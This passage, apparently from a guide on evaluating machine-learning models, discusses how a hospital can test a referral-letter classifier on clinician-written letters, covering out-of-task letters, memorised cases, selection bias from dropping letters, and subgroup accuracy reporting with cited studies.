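Independence is a separate problem. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied programming training data in which language models write both the solutions and the tests used to filter them. They warn that the tests may reject correct solutions, and their human reviewers found substantial blind spots in the tests. The hospital would create a similar loop if it let a language model screen the clinicians' answers. The model in training might then share the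 screener's mistakes, just as GPT-4o's labels on both sides could have hidden an error in the study by McKenzie and colleagues.

### Strange letters that lower the score

Suppose 40 of the 200 letters come from a clinician who likes puzzles. One letter describes a patient with three rare diseases, another is really a discharge summary, and a third is about a dog. These letters would do very well on every check, because they would be easy for a classifier to recognize, far from any generated letter in embedding space, and full of surprising tokens. But they don't belong to the task, so they violate the fifth premise.

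Model A, which weighs symptoms as a clinician would, might get 98 percent of the other 160 letters right but only half of these 40. Its total would be about 88 percent, not far above the 84 percent that Model B gets on the earlier set by using the first-sentence rule. The hospital might then wrongly conclude that Model A uses a shortcut, and reject a good model.

A case can also be realistic but belong to a different task. The records in MedNLI come from intensive care, where severe illness is much more common than elsewhere. Test letters written by intensive-care specialists could therefore misrepresent how a model handles referrals from family doctors.

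The hospital can ask other clinicians to answer each letter and to judge whether it could plausibly arrive on an ordinary day. If they do no better than the model on the strange letters, the model's errors on those letters are weak evidence that it is using a shortcut.

Geva and colleagues used another method to tell unfamiliar writing from real difficulty. They moved 10 to 30 percent of one writer's test examples into the training data and removed other examples to keep its size the same. On two data sets, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so those examples weren't inherently hard. On the third, it hardly changed. For the hospital, such an improvement wouldn't prove that the writing was merely unfamiliar, because a model can also learn to handle one clinician's puzzles. Other clinicians still have to decide whether the letters belong in the test.

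### Cases the model already knows

The checks compare the clinicians' letters only with the generator's output, but the hospital's model may have been built from a language model already trained on published case reports. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of specialist knowledge, without seeing the pictures. Training a smaller model on MMMU's other questions barely improved its score, so GPT-4o probably relied on knowledge from its training rather than on patterns in the test.

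The model can use general medical knowledge to judge referral letters, but it shouldn't rely on memory of a particular case. The clinicians should therefore invent new patients, and the hospital should keep the letters unpublished. The engineer can also test the language model on the clinicians' letters before she trains it on the generated ones. If it already gets 90 percent right, a score of 95 percent after training is little evidence of what it learned from the generated letters. If she suspects that the model remembers a case, a clinician can change the decisive detail and see whether the model still gives the old answer.

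### Dropping the letters that look generated

If 140 of the clinicians' letters follow the generator's pattern, the hospital could expose Model B's shortcut by testing only on the other 60, where the model would score about 50 percent. But scores on those 60 would not estimate how well a model handles the clinicians' letters in general. If the 60 letters were also shorter or described rarer diseases, that could explain a low score instead.

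Selecting letters for their distance from the generator's output also makes the checks easier to pass. Even if the clinicians wrote exactly like the generator, the 50 farthest letters would look unusual as a group, so their distance would be no evidence that the clinicians write differently from it.

Brown and colleagues found that selection can greatly change a test's mix of questions. They removed the 54 percent of VSI-Bench's questions that a model could most easily answer without the video. This removed 85.7 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, but only 2.3 percent of the easy ones. They therefore released the remaining questions as a separate test, not as a replacement.

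Their filter did remove shortcuts. Before the filtering, a model trained on similar questions scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it. The gap grew to 16.7 points after the filtering, but averaged 12.4 when they instead removed the same number of questions at random. The engineer should make the same comparison if she drops any letters, because a smaller set can give a different score by chance.

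Selection can also lower difficulty. When Gureja and colleagues required solutions to pass more tests, the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

The hospital can avoid the problem by keeping all 200 letters and reporting accuracy separately for those near the generator's output and those far from it. Suppose Model A gets 137 of the 140 familiar letters and 58 of the other 60 right:

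| Clinicians' letters | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to generated letters | 140 | 98% | 98% |
| Unlike generated letters | 60 | 97% | 50% |
| All | 200 | 98% | 84% |

The split keeps information that would be lost by dropping letters. For example, if only 10 percent of real letters mention the alarming symptom late, Model B would be correct about 93 percent of the time in practice (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 50). That figure can't be calculated from its score on the 60 letters alone.

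In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that overall scores can hide large groups of cases like these 60. They searched common benchmarks for subsets of unfamiliar cases on which models did worse the more accurate they were on familiar data. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the unfamiliar cases, although the overall results suggested that better models did better everywhere.

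With only 200 letters, a search like this will also turn up some bad-looking groups by chance, so the engineer should choose the groups before she sees the model's answers. If embeddings don't capture where in a letter the symptom appears, she should group the letters by structure as well as by distance. She should report the number of letters in each group, because an accuracy of 50 percent on 60 letters has a margin of error of about 13 points. A second clinician should answer the letters in both groups. If the clinician does equally well on both and the model does much worse on the unfamiliar letters, the difficulty of those letters is unlikely to explain the model's drop.
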